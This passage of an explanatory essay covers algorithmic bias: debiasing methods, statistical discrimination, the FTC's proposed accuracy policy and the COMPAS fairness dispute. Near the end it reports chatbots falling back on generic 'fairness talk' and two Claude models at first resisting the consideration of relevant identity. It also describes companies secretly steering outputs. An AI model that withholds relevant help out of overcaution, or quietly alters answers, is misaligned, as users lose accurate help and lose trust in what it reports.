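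Editing a model's internal representation is more targeted. Like the word embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues tested, a language model turns each word into a list of numbers. Engineers can feed it pairs of texts that differ only in a person's sex, subtract one list from the other, and average the differences to estimate a direction $v$ that stands for sex. If $v$ has length 1, they can remove that direction from any list $h$ while the model is running:

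$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

In a simplified example with lists of two numbers, a man's résumé might produce (0.9, 0.4) and a woman's (0.1, 0.4). The direction for sex is then (1, 0), and after the edit both résumés become (0, 0.4), so later calculations give the same result for both. The engineers need labelled examples to find the direction, but they don't need to know the sex of the people whose résumés the model will process. They also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial system seldom have. In a real model, information about sex may be spread over many directions, and a mention of a women's college may reintroduce it.

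### Whether the fault lies in the data or the design

In June 2020, researchers disagreed publicly about the cause of bias in PULSE, a Duke University program that takes a blurred picture of a face and generates a sharp face that would match it when shrunk. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE relied on a network trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

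Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange. One researcher argued that the choice of loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, would affect the faces even if the data covered the whole American population. Another, Charles Isbell, objected that LeCun's framing took responsibility away from the designer. LeCun answered the next day that he had never meant data was the only cause. He said bias could also come from the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he maintained that data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features, and he recommended training on equal numbers from each category.

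LeCun replied in 17 tweets and ended by asking for a less emotional discussion, which many readers found condescending. Gebru withdrew from the exchange. Their technical views were closer than the quarrel made them seem, since LeCun's list of causes already went well beyond data. Gebru mainly objected to treating bias as a purely technical matter. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted, she had said that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

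PULSE's developers blamed unbalanced training data. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, they retrained the system on more diverse pictures, and its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%, so it still got race wrong in at least a tenth of cases.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues on technical grounds that cleaning the data can never be enough, because real data are messy and designers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble. Choices that look neutral, such as how long to train, can also contribute to bias. A network tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, can have a similar effect, because a pattern found in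 only a few records is easily lost.

If Hooker is right, engineers are more responsible for bias, but they also have more ways to reduce it, some of them cheaper than collecting data on everyone. One is to change the objective, as Li and colleagues did in their hiring simulations.

### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that correcting bias often doesn't make a model less accurate, though many people assume it must. Their reason is what researchers call model multiplicity: most prediction tasks have many possible models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

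Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of the men and three of the women would repay. Model A approves four men and two women, so it wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects one woman. Model B approves three of each, but it wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects another. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants, and with either one the lender makes six loans and five borrowers repay. But Model A approves men at twice the rate of women, while Model B approves both at the same rate. A lender that measures only accuracy has no reason to prefer Model B and may never find it.

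Closing the gap in approval rates is harder when the groups have different base rates. Suppose four of the five men and two of the five women would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those six, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points. A model that makes one mistake can narrow the gap to 20 points at best. A model that makes two can close it, by rejecting one man who would repay and approving one woman who would not. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Above a certain level of accuracy, a model can't close the gap without becoming less accurate, but few real models are accurate enough for that limit to matter.

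However, this arithmetic relies on hindsight. It shows that a fairer set of decisions exists, but it does not provide a model that will make those decisions about new applicants. The simplest way to look for one is to train the same kind of model many times. The results differ because each run involves some chance, such as which records the trainer samples. The firm can then keep the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough.

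In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained many models on public lending, employment and mortgage datasets to look for less discriminatory ones. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training a model cost about $0.00004.

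A bank should probably expect less, because Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records and expect models trained on the much larger datasets common in industry to vary less. A model may also have a small gap by luck on the data used to choose it. To allow for this, Laufer and colleagues picked the model with the smallest gap out of 100 and then tested it on different people. On a dataset of American incomes, its gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. Performance improved slightly for one type of model and fell slightly for another. On a small German credit dataset, they found no reliable reduction in the gap.

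### Why a firm would look

One objection is that a company gains nothing from finding Model B. If two models earn the same, a company that cares only about earnings will stop at the first one it finds. Black and colleagues largely agree, and their main example shows the problem.

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternative models with smaller gaps. Their performance fell within the original model's range of uncertainty, so the monitor counted them as equally good. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy, and declined to adopt the approach. The work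 took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The case is good evidence that fairer alternatives exist in a working business. It is weaker evidence that they cost nothing, because a difference too small to measure reliably can still be real, and an extra loss of 0.2% on a billion dollars of loans is $2 million.

Black and colleagues propose to change the incentive through law. In US disparate impact cases, the person suing usually has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, although the company has the data, the staff and the model. Their proposal would require the company to show that it had reasonably searched for one before using a model with unequal effects. The company would have to collect or infer applicants' race and sex, measure the gap between groups, compare alternatives during development and record why it stopped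 looking. Developers already compare many models for accuracy, so measuring the gap as well would often take little extra work.

Hays and colleagues argue that a firm should keep training models as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth more to it than the cost of another model. Outsiders can also use this rule to estimate how much a firm values reducing the gap. If the firm stopped when another $10 of training could be expected to cut the gap by a tenth of a percentage point, it valued a full point at no more than $100.

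American regulators have been inconsistent about how much a firm should have to spend. In 2020 the US housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

Some repairs need no legal pressure because they also make the model more accurate. Better data on a neglected group, for example, can help a lender find good borrowers it has been turning away. When a repair doesn't benefit the company in this way, the view that engineers can correct bias depends on rules they cannot make themselves. Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on "proper regulation", including stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked such regulation.

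## The view that uneven outputs can be accurate and that correction distorts them

Critics of correction argue that a gap between groups can be accurate, while people who expect bias and people who want to repair it both tend to treat a gap as a sign of trouble. According to the critics, if the groups really differ on average in whatever the system predicts, a system that shows no gap is mistaken, and an engineer who removes the gap makes it less accurate. Economists developed this argument about human employers in the early 1970s. In 2026 a US agency proposed to hold AI companies to a related idea.

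### Statistical discrimination

Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) and Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) explained how an unprejudiced employer could still treat people from two groups differently. A test gives only a rough idea of an applicant's skill, so an employer who wants the best guess will combine the score with what they know about the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

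Suppose skill averages 60 points in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The employer's test measures skill with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. If skill and error both follow bell curves, the best prediction is a weighted average:

$$\text{predicted skill}=r\times\text{test score}+(1-r)\times\text{group average}$$

The weight $r$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in skill. Here it is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. An applicant from group A who scores 70 therefore gets a prediction of 65, and one from group B with the same score gets 60. Neither prediction is biased in the statistical sense. If the employer hired a hundred people from group B who had scored 70, their true skill would average about 60, because a score that far above the group's average is usually partly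 due to luck.

An employer who ignored group membership would predict less accurately. If each group had the same number of applicants, his best guess for anyone who scored 70 would be about 63.4. On average, that is 1.6 points too low for those in group A and 3.4 points too high for those in group B.

Some corrections would increase the disparity. When two applicants from different groups have the same score, the gap between the employer's estimates of them is $(1-r)$ times the difference between the group averages, where $r$ is the test's reliability. Halving the test's error raises $r$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and shrinks the gap from 5 points to 2. But if the employer abolishes the test because group B does worse on it, he has only the group averages to go on, and the gap grows from 5 points to 10.

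Phelps also considered groups with the same average. Suppose both average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A score of 70 then gives a prediction of 66 for an applicant from group A and 60 for one from group B, while a score of 30 gives 34 and 40. The test's lower reliability for group B reduces the predictions for its strong applicants and raises them for its weak ones.

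Arrow examined how the averages could come about. Suppose training for skilled work costs $3,000 and a skilled job pays $5,000 more than an unskilled one. Employers can't tell who has trained until people start work, and they then demote anyone who hasn't. If employers offer skilled jobs to one group, each member who trains gains $2,000, so most of them train, as the employers expected. If employers assume that members of another group haven't trained and offer them only unskilled jobs, those people would lose $3,000 by training, so they don't train and the assumption proves correct. This can happen even if the groups started with identical abilities. A model built from the resulting records would be accurate, and employers who relied on it would keep the difference going.

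Arrow's result complicates the case against correction, but ignoring real differences can still harm people. A breast cancer calculator that left out sex would alarm men and falsely reassure women. A lender who approves people unlikely to repay may leave them in debt. If the makers of a system correct it secretly, its users can't allow for the correction.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a legal theory based on the worry about secret corrections. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency has used the same test for deception since 1984. A company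 deceives if something it says, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and if the matter affects the consumer's decisions.

The FTC begins with marketing claims, such as Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's presentation of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers from such claims, and from the general promise of a tool that solves people's problems, "a reasonable expectation that AI systems aim to give truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law*, 2026). The FTC also argues that a system's ability to "make accurate predictions, correctly solve problems, or make good decisions" depends on the absence of hidden ideological bias (quoted by the technology policy group TechFreedom, 2026).

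The agency also cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI outputs any further, which PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The figure suggests that users rely heavily on the answers, but it is poor evidence of what they think the company was aiming for.

Under the FTC's theory, a company deceives its users if it trains a model to put another aim ahead of accuracy and doesn't tell them. One example is a company that alters answers to factual questions to correct what it regards as "historical injustices". According to Stanford Law School, the analysis would be the same if the company altered the answers to make money or to obey a state law.

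The company could cure the deception by making clear that it "is prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", according to a paragraph reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be. A company could therefore sell a heavily steered model if it disclosed the steering clearly enough.

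Hallucinations, the unintended false statements that language models produce, do not in themselves count as deception. The FTC attributes them to "technological and resource limitations", so its test concerns what the company intended, not how often the model is wrong. By the same reasoning, a résumé screener that underrates women because of its training data has not been steered, but one whose makers quietly raised women's scores may have been. Companies remain liable for specific false claims about how well their systems work, which Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the agency, accepts as settled law.

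The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), in a comment on behalf of the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, warned against treating all hallucinations alike, because developers may be able to prevent many of them as the technology improves. Leaving them in would then also be a design choice.

The FTC applies its theory to state laws against algorithmic discrimination, using Colorado's as its example. It fears that companies will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results, and says that obeying a state law would not excuse deceiving users. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it where the two conflict, even though the FTC Act doesn't expressly say so.

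In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation. President Trump then tried other means, including Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". That wording treats the unaltered outputs as truthful. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months.

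Both sitting FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August 2026 the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed. A final version would tell companies how the agency intends to apply section 5, but it would create no new legal duties.

### Whether there is an accurate original

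The attorneys general asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. They think it falsely assumes that a model's outputs are neutral until someone interferes. They write that companies shape outputs from the start by choosing the training data and then training the model further. The data can also make a model less accurate for some people. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cites a news report about a genetic risk tool that worked less well for non-white patients because its large training set lacked racial diversity.

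Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to. In the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the patterns of the text it learned from, whether or not that text is true. A model with only this training is also unsuitable for many useful tasks, and may keep generating text after it has completed an answer. Developers therefore train it further, and preference training in particular requires them to decide what a good answer is.

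This is a strong argument against the assumption in the executive order, but it doesn't show that every alteration is harmless. If a company changed a model's answer to a question about crime rates, the new answer could still be false, however many choices had already shaped the model. The three groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong.

Adjusting models to satisfy discrimination law sometimes reduces their accuracy, as Laufer and colleagues' proof about closing gaps in approval rates shows. The attorneys general are therefore also wrong to write that it doesn't.

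A separate objection is that the government should not judge accuracy at all. Public Knowledge and its partners imagine an agency that makes newspapers carry a prominent disclaimer if it thinks they put ideology ahead of truth. They add that the FTC has already taken a side by naming "so-called 'equity'" as an aim that might displace accuracy. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. TechFreedom considers even the disclosure option unconstitutional, because the government would be forcing companies to label themselves partisan.

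Some opponents of state regulation agree. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer share the FTC's alarm about state laws. They cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws nationwide, most of them in the states, and fear that companies will have to design every product for the strictest state. But they want Congress to settle the matter, and they reject "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. In a *Public Comment* for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the rules still burden innovation and expression.

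Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the proposal is narrower than its rhetoric suggests. In his reading, the FTC would police what companies claim about their models, and would not sue over a chatbot's answers merely because they were left-wing. A company could make its chatbot as progressive as it liked, as long as it had not led users to expect otherwise.

He objects to how easily the FTC finds such a promise. The agency treats selling a general problem-solving tool as an implied claim that the tool is free of ideology. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, it had refused to treat pure silence as deception, because almost anything could then qualify. The FTC's reasoning about implied claims could extend well beyond politics. Moriarty suggests that users might reasonably expect a chatbot's product recommendations to serve their interests rather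 than those of advertisers. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers say about their products and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

Disclosure also weakens the claim that federal law overrides state laws. If a company can obey a state's law and tell its users what it has done, it can comply with both state and federal rules. Moriarty concludes that the FTC must instead argue that state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. Courts have narrowed the doctrine behind that argument, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide whether federal law overrides a state's.

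### Accurate about what?

Whether accurate predictions lead to good decisions depends on what is being predicted, though the FTC mentions the two together as though one produced the other. A model can match its data and still be wrong about the world, or it can be right about a group and wrong about an individual member.

In its comment, the ACLU (2026) cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively. The algorithm may have been right about who was looking hardest, but that is not what an employer wants to know about a candidate. Similarly, in Mayson's account of risk scores, a model can predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes. In such cases, a correction may bring the output closer to the truth. People who say that a correction distorts the output therefore need to show that what the model is trained to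 predict measures what the user cares about, which they can't do just by showing that it predicts accurately.

Phelps's employer meets this standard, since he wants skill and predicts skill. His predictions are right on average for each group at every test score, but he still treats equally skilled people very differently. Suppose he hires everyone with a predicted skill of at least 62. Applicants from group A then need a test score of 64, and those from group B need 74. An applicant whose true skill is 70 has a 73% chance of being hired if she is in group A and a 34% chance if she is in group B.

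He could instead hire the same number of people with a single test cut-off of about 67. Both applicants would then have a 63% chance. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, group B's share of the hires would rise from 10% to 27%, and the average skill of those hired would fall by about half a point. Different assumptions would change the size of this loss but not eliminate it, and accuracy alone can't settle whether treating equally skilled people equally is worth the loss. US law settled the question for employment tests in 1991 by banning separate cut-offs by race or sex. The ban limits engineers who want to help a disadvantaged group, but it also forbids the more accurate rule in this example, which would hurt such a group.

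The case against correction is strongest for questions of fact. If someone asks what share of American nurses are women, the correct answer is a large majority, and a company that secretly moved the figure closer to half would mislead them. A story about a nurse can use either pronoun, so accuracy gives the company no reason to prefer one.

Decisions about people are harder to fit into the FTC's theory. The ACLU argues that discriminating in hiring is conduct, so a law against it doesn't force anyone to say something false. It also notes that the FTC offers no evidence that reasonable consumers expect AI systems to ignore discrimination law. Employers who buy a screening tool presumably want one that won't get them sued, so an adjustment that keeps the tool legal is part of what they paid for.

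But the ACLU's line between speech and conduct is less clear for scores used to make decisions. A lender who reads that an applicant has a 5% chance of default will take it as a statement of fact. If the software company has lowered the figure for some groups without saying so, the lender will misjudge the loans, however good the company's reasons. The company can avoid this by reporting its best estimate and making any adjustment for fairness in a separate, visible rule, where the law permits one. It can also choose, from several models that predict equally well, the one with the smallest gap between groups, as Black and colleagues recommend. Even someone who accepts the FTC's theory would have little reason to object to that choice, because it doesn't falsify any estimates.

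Disclosure is less useful to the people a system evaluates. A notice in the software would reach the employer or landlord who uses it, but a rejected applicant would probably never see it. The FTC has used a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, to protect such people. It used the act against RealPage, a tenant-screening company whose reports had wrongly linked some prospective tenants to criminal records.

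## The view that correcting bias is a political choice

Engineers who correct a model for bias and critics who would leave it alone because it is accurate both need a standard to judge it by. Some researchers in law, sociology and computer science argue that choosing this standard is a political decision, because each standard favours different people and mathematics can't be used to decide whose interests should come first. Their usual example is COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

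### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, calculated the scores from answers to 137 questions, which defendants gave or officials took from criminal records. Northpointe did not disclose the calculations, according to *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the company labelled scores up to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

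The reporters tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. They counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. Their main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white people.

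| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a flag meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups (63% and 59%), so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a Black defendant.

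Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS met Northpointe's standard and failed ProPublica's. She also checked whether age and criminal record explained the gap in false positives. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

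Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important problem in ProPublica's two-year datasets. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than their wide use suggests, but the two standards would conflict with other percentages too.

### Why both sides could be right

Take a group of 1,000 people with a base rate $p$. If a tool misses a share FNR of those who reoffend, it correctly flags $1{,}000\times p\times(1-\text{FNR})$ people. Let PPV, the tool's precision, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are then $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $1{,}000\times(1-p)$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

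$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 80% of reoffenders and has a precision of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and 100 of the other 500 people, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the other 800 people, or 5%. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group.

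Equalizing the false positive rates means giving up something else. Lowering the first group's rate to 5% at the same precision would limit the tool to 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Raising the second group's rate to 20% would also equalize them, but the tool would flag 120 more people who don't reoffend, and precision in that group would fall to 50%.

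Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to accept unequal precision and use a different cut-off for each group. Broward County might, for example, have raised the cut-off for Black defendants until their error rates matched those of white defendants. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS would then have flagged about 380 fewer Black defendants who had no new arrest, and rated as low risk about 375 more who did have one. Among flagged defendants, 70% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants would have had a new arrest. Some people would call this a correction, and others a new bias against white defendants.

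The result holds only under certain conditions. If the base rates are equal, a tool can have equal precision and equal error rates. If the tool never flags anyone wrongly, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Even when the conflict arises, a tool can have equal precision and equal false positive rates if its miss rates differ, or it can equalise both error rates if precision differs. Balayn and Gürses (2021) therefore overstate the conflict when they write in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights, that only one of these measures can hold at a time.

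Mullainathan, who thinks biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, helped to prove a related result for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call the average score of those who don't reoffend $x$ and of those who do $y$. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, because a hundred people with a score of 30% include thirty reoffenders. So in each group

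$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\quad\text{or}\quad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

$x$ equals $1-y$ when the base rate is 50%, and a quarter of $1-y$ when it is 20%. The same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both equations only if $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This is true however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

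Both results apply to whatever outcome the data record, which for COMPAS is arrests. If half of each group reoffended, but police caught all the reoffenders in one group and only 40% of those in the other, the recorded base rates would be 50% and 20%. The conflict would then come from unequal policing, and 300 of every 800 people recorded as law-abiding in the second group would have reoffended. Chouldechova acknowledges that differences of this kind could make her tests misleading.

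### Whose errors matter

A defendant who won't reoffend has most to lose from a high false positive rate, while a judge who has just seen a flag wants to know its precision. How much each measure should matter to them depends on what the court does with the score. If flagged defendants serve twelve months and others six, false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants mean that, among those who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about 1.3 months longer on average. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If flagged people get a place on a useful programme, a false positive is a benefit, and the group with fewer false positives may have the stronger complaint.

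Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, say that mathematics cannot settle a conflict between definitions of fairness, so the choice has to depend on the social setting. When a firm screens résumés, wrongly accepting someone makes a little extra work for the firm, while wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chances. In criminal justice, they would worry most about unequal false positives, because those keep people locked up. They present these as value judgements that others may reject.

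Balayn and Gürses cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who suggests that people who think a gap in recorded outcomes reflects individual choices can accept measures that take the records as given, such as error rates. Those who think the gap reflects unfair inequality may want more equal outputs whatever the records show. If Binns is right, much of the argument about measures is about why the groups differ. Research can help to explain the differences, but people will still disagree about how much responsibility individuals bear for choices they made in bad circumstances.

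### What a fairness measure leaves out

A measure computed from a model's outputs also does not cover the decision that affects someone's life. Suppose a tool flags 30% of harmless defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule half of the flags in one group and a quarter in the other, they detain 15% of the harmless people in the first group and 22.5% in the second. Selbst and colleagues describe leaving out the judges' decisions as a failure to model the whole system, and think engineers are prone to it because their training rewards code that works anywhere.

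In law and ordinary morality, whether an action is wrong often depends on the reason for it as well as the result. An employer can legally fire a woman for stealing but not for being a woman, and a count of dismissals wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The meaning of discrimination also changes as people campaign, vote and bring lawsuits. Selbst and colleagues argue that writing one meaning into software takes a side, and that doing so without an open process is undemocratic.

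Introducing a score may also change what an institution values. Courts punish people for several reasons, including deterrence, retribution, rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A risk score helps only with the last of these. If judges see a precise number for danger and nothing comparable for the other aims, they may give danger more weight. Selbst and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens.

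Their most far-reaching complaint is that an engineer who starts with a model and improves it never has to ask whether anyone should build it. They advise against building a tool when people deeply disagree about what would be fair, or when nobody understands the setting well enough to know whether the tool would make things worse. That advice is hard to apply because people also deeply disagree about fairness in hiring, lending and education, so taken literally it would rule out most of the tools that researchers in the field study.

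Balayn and Gürses are more concerned with who makes the choice. They reviewed European Union policy papers on AI and found that most treated better datasets as the main remedy for discrimination. They argue that this focus lets the companies that supply AI systems decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough, and that it draws attention away from other effects of AI, such as the growing dependence of schools and hospitals on a few large technology firms.

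One of their examples is a job platform that sends online tests to equal shares of each group, including blind applicants. If the blind applicants can't complete the tests, the platform's outputs are equal but the results are very unequal. Another is a university that admits equal shares of men and women, but chooses the best-qualified men and picks women more or less at random. The equal admission rates would hide an injustice to the better-qualified women who were turned away.

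They would keep debiasing for the narrow uses it suits. For other uses, they want independent audits, a right for the people affected to demand an audit, and the power to have harmful systems banned. They also want strict limits on access to sensitive data, which could make the audits harder, since an auditor usually needs to know people's race or sex to compare groups.

The case against company discretion is convincing but incomplete, because companies have that discretion whether or not they debias their systems. A company that never thinks about fairness still chooses the target, the data and the cut-off. Debiasing at least requires a company to state a measure of fairness, which outsiders can then dispute. The danger is that a regulator will accept the company's measure and consider the matter closed.

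### Negotiating bias instead of removing it

Questions about when to consider someone's sex, race or culture come up in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that debiasing encourages developers to make models ignore identity, because a stereotype is a more obvious failure than an answer that overlooks something relevant. They think there is "no neutral default". For example, a child's sex may affect how distress shows and how readily doctors diagnose autism. A chatbot that disregards sex when a parent asks about a child's behaviour could therefore overlook autism in the same children that doctors have missed.

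They propose that models practise what they call bias negotiation. The model would consider which aspects of identity might matter in each case, state its assumptions and the reasons for them, and ask for missing context. It would also express uncertainty and invite the user to correct it. A fixed set of questions could not fully test this, because much of it happens over several exchanges.

To show that models already have some of the necessary knowledge, Dunivin and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess the sex of people who had written angry reviews of doctors. With a plain prompt, it answered "woman" almost every time and was right in 53% of cases. When they told it to consider emotion and style, its accuracy rose to 62% overall and was 70% in the 79 reviews where it cited such evidence. The model had evidently learned a stereotype with some truth to it. But even in those 79 reviews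 it misidentified 42% of the men as women, so an assistant that acted on its guess would often be wrong about the user's sex.

They also interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. Some answers weighed the usefulness of knowledge about groups against the risk of harm, but others avoided hard trade-offs or fell back on generic "fairness talk". Two Claude models from Anthropic at first resisted considering identity and stressed that they should treat each person as an individual. Chatbots may not act the way they say they do in interviews, and companies have since released much stronger models.

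Bias negotiation gives users a chance to object to an assumption while the objection can still make a difference. Designers would still make the political choice, because they would train the model on when to raise the subject of race and whose values to respect. Bias negotiation also offers little to a defendant with a COMPAS score, who has no conversation in which to object.

### What technical work can still settle

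Once people have chosen a standard, engineers can apply it well or badly. US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. Small groups often fail this test by chance alone, and it can miss a real gap between large groups. If an employer accepts 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the employer passes even though chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Ferrara has developed tests that adapt to the size of each group and identify groups too small to support a conclusion. An auditor can use them without taking a position on how much inequality is acceptable.

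Better prediction also makes the conflict between standards less severe. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, suppose that precision rises from 80% to 95% and the miss rate falls from 20% to 5%. The false positive rate then falls from 20% to 5% in the first group and from 5% to 1.25% in the second. People can still object to the remaining gap, but far fewer innocent people in either group are flagged. It is doubtful that anyone could predict crime that well. In Broward County, 39% of the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years.

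Some errors should be corrected under any theory of fairness, such as a clerk entering twelve previous arrests for someone who has had one. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the Harvard Data Science Review, uses public records to infer parts of the COMPAS formula and suggests that courts may often have received miscalculated scores. Defendants have trouble finding such mistakes when the formula is secret, so publishing it would help under any standard.

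Other problems involve a political choice even though they look purely technical. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The label exaggerated women's risk relative to men's, which violates the principle Northpointe used to defend COMPAS on race. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Using it would have made the labels more accurate, but it would have meant scoring men and women by different rules, which some people object to on principle.

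Refusing to choose a standard leaves the existing rule in place. An engineer who leaves a calibrated score unadjusted and applies one cut-off to everyone accepts unequal false positive rates wherever base rates differ. A court that abandons scores still relies on judges to estimate risk, and the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to their estimates too. Chouldechova points to a large body of research showing that tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and she warns against abandoning the tools because of bad headlines.

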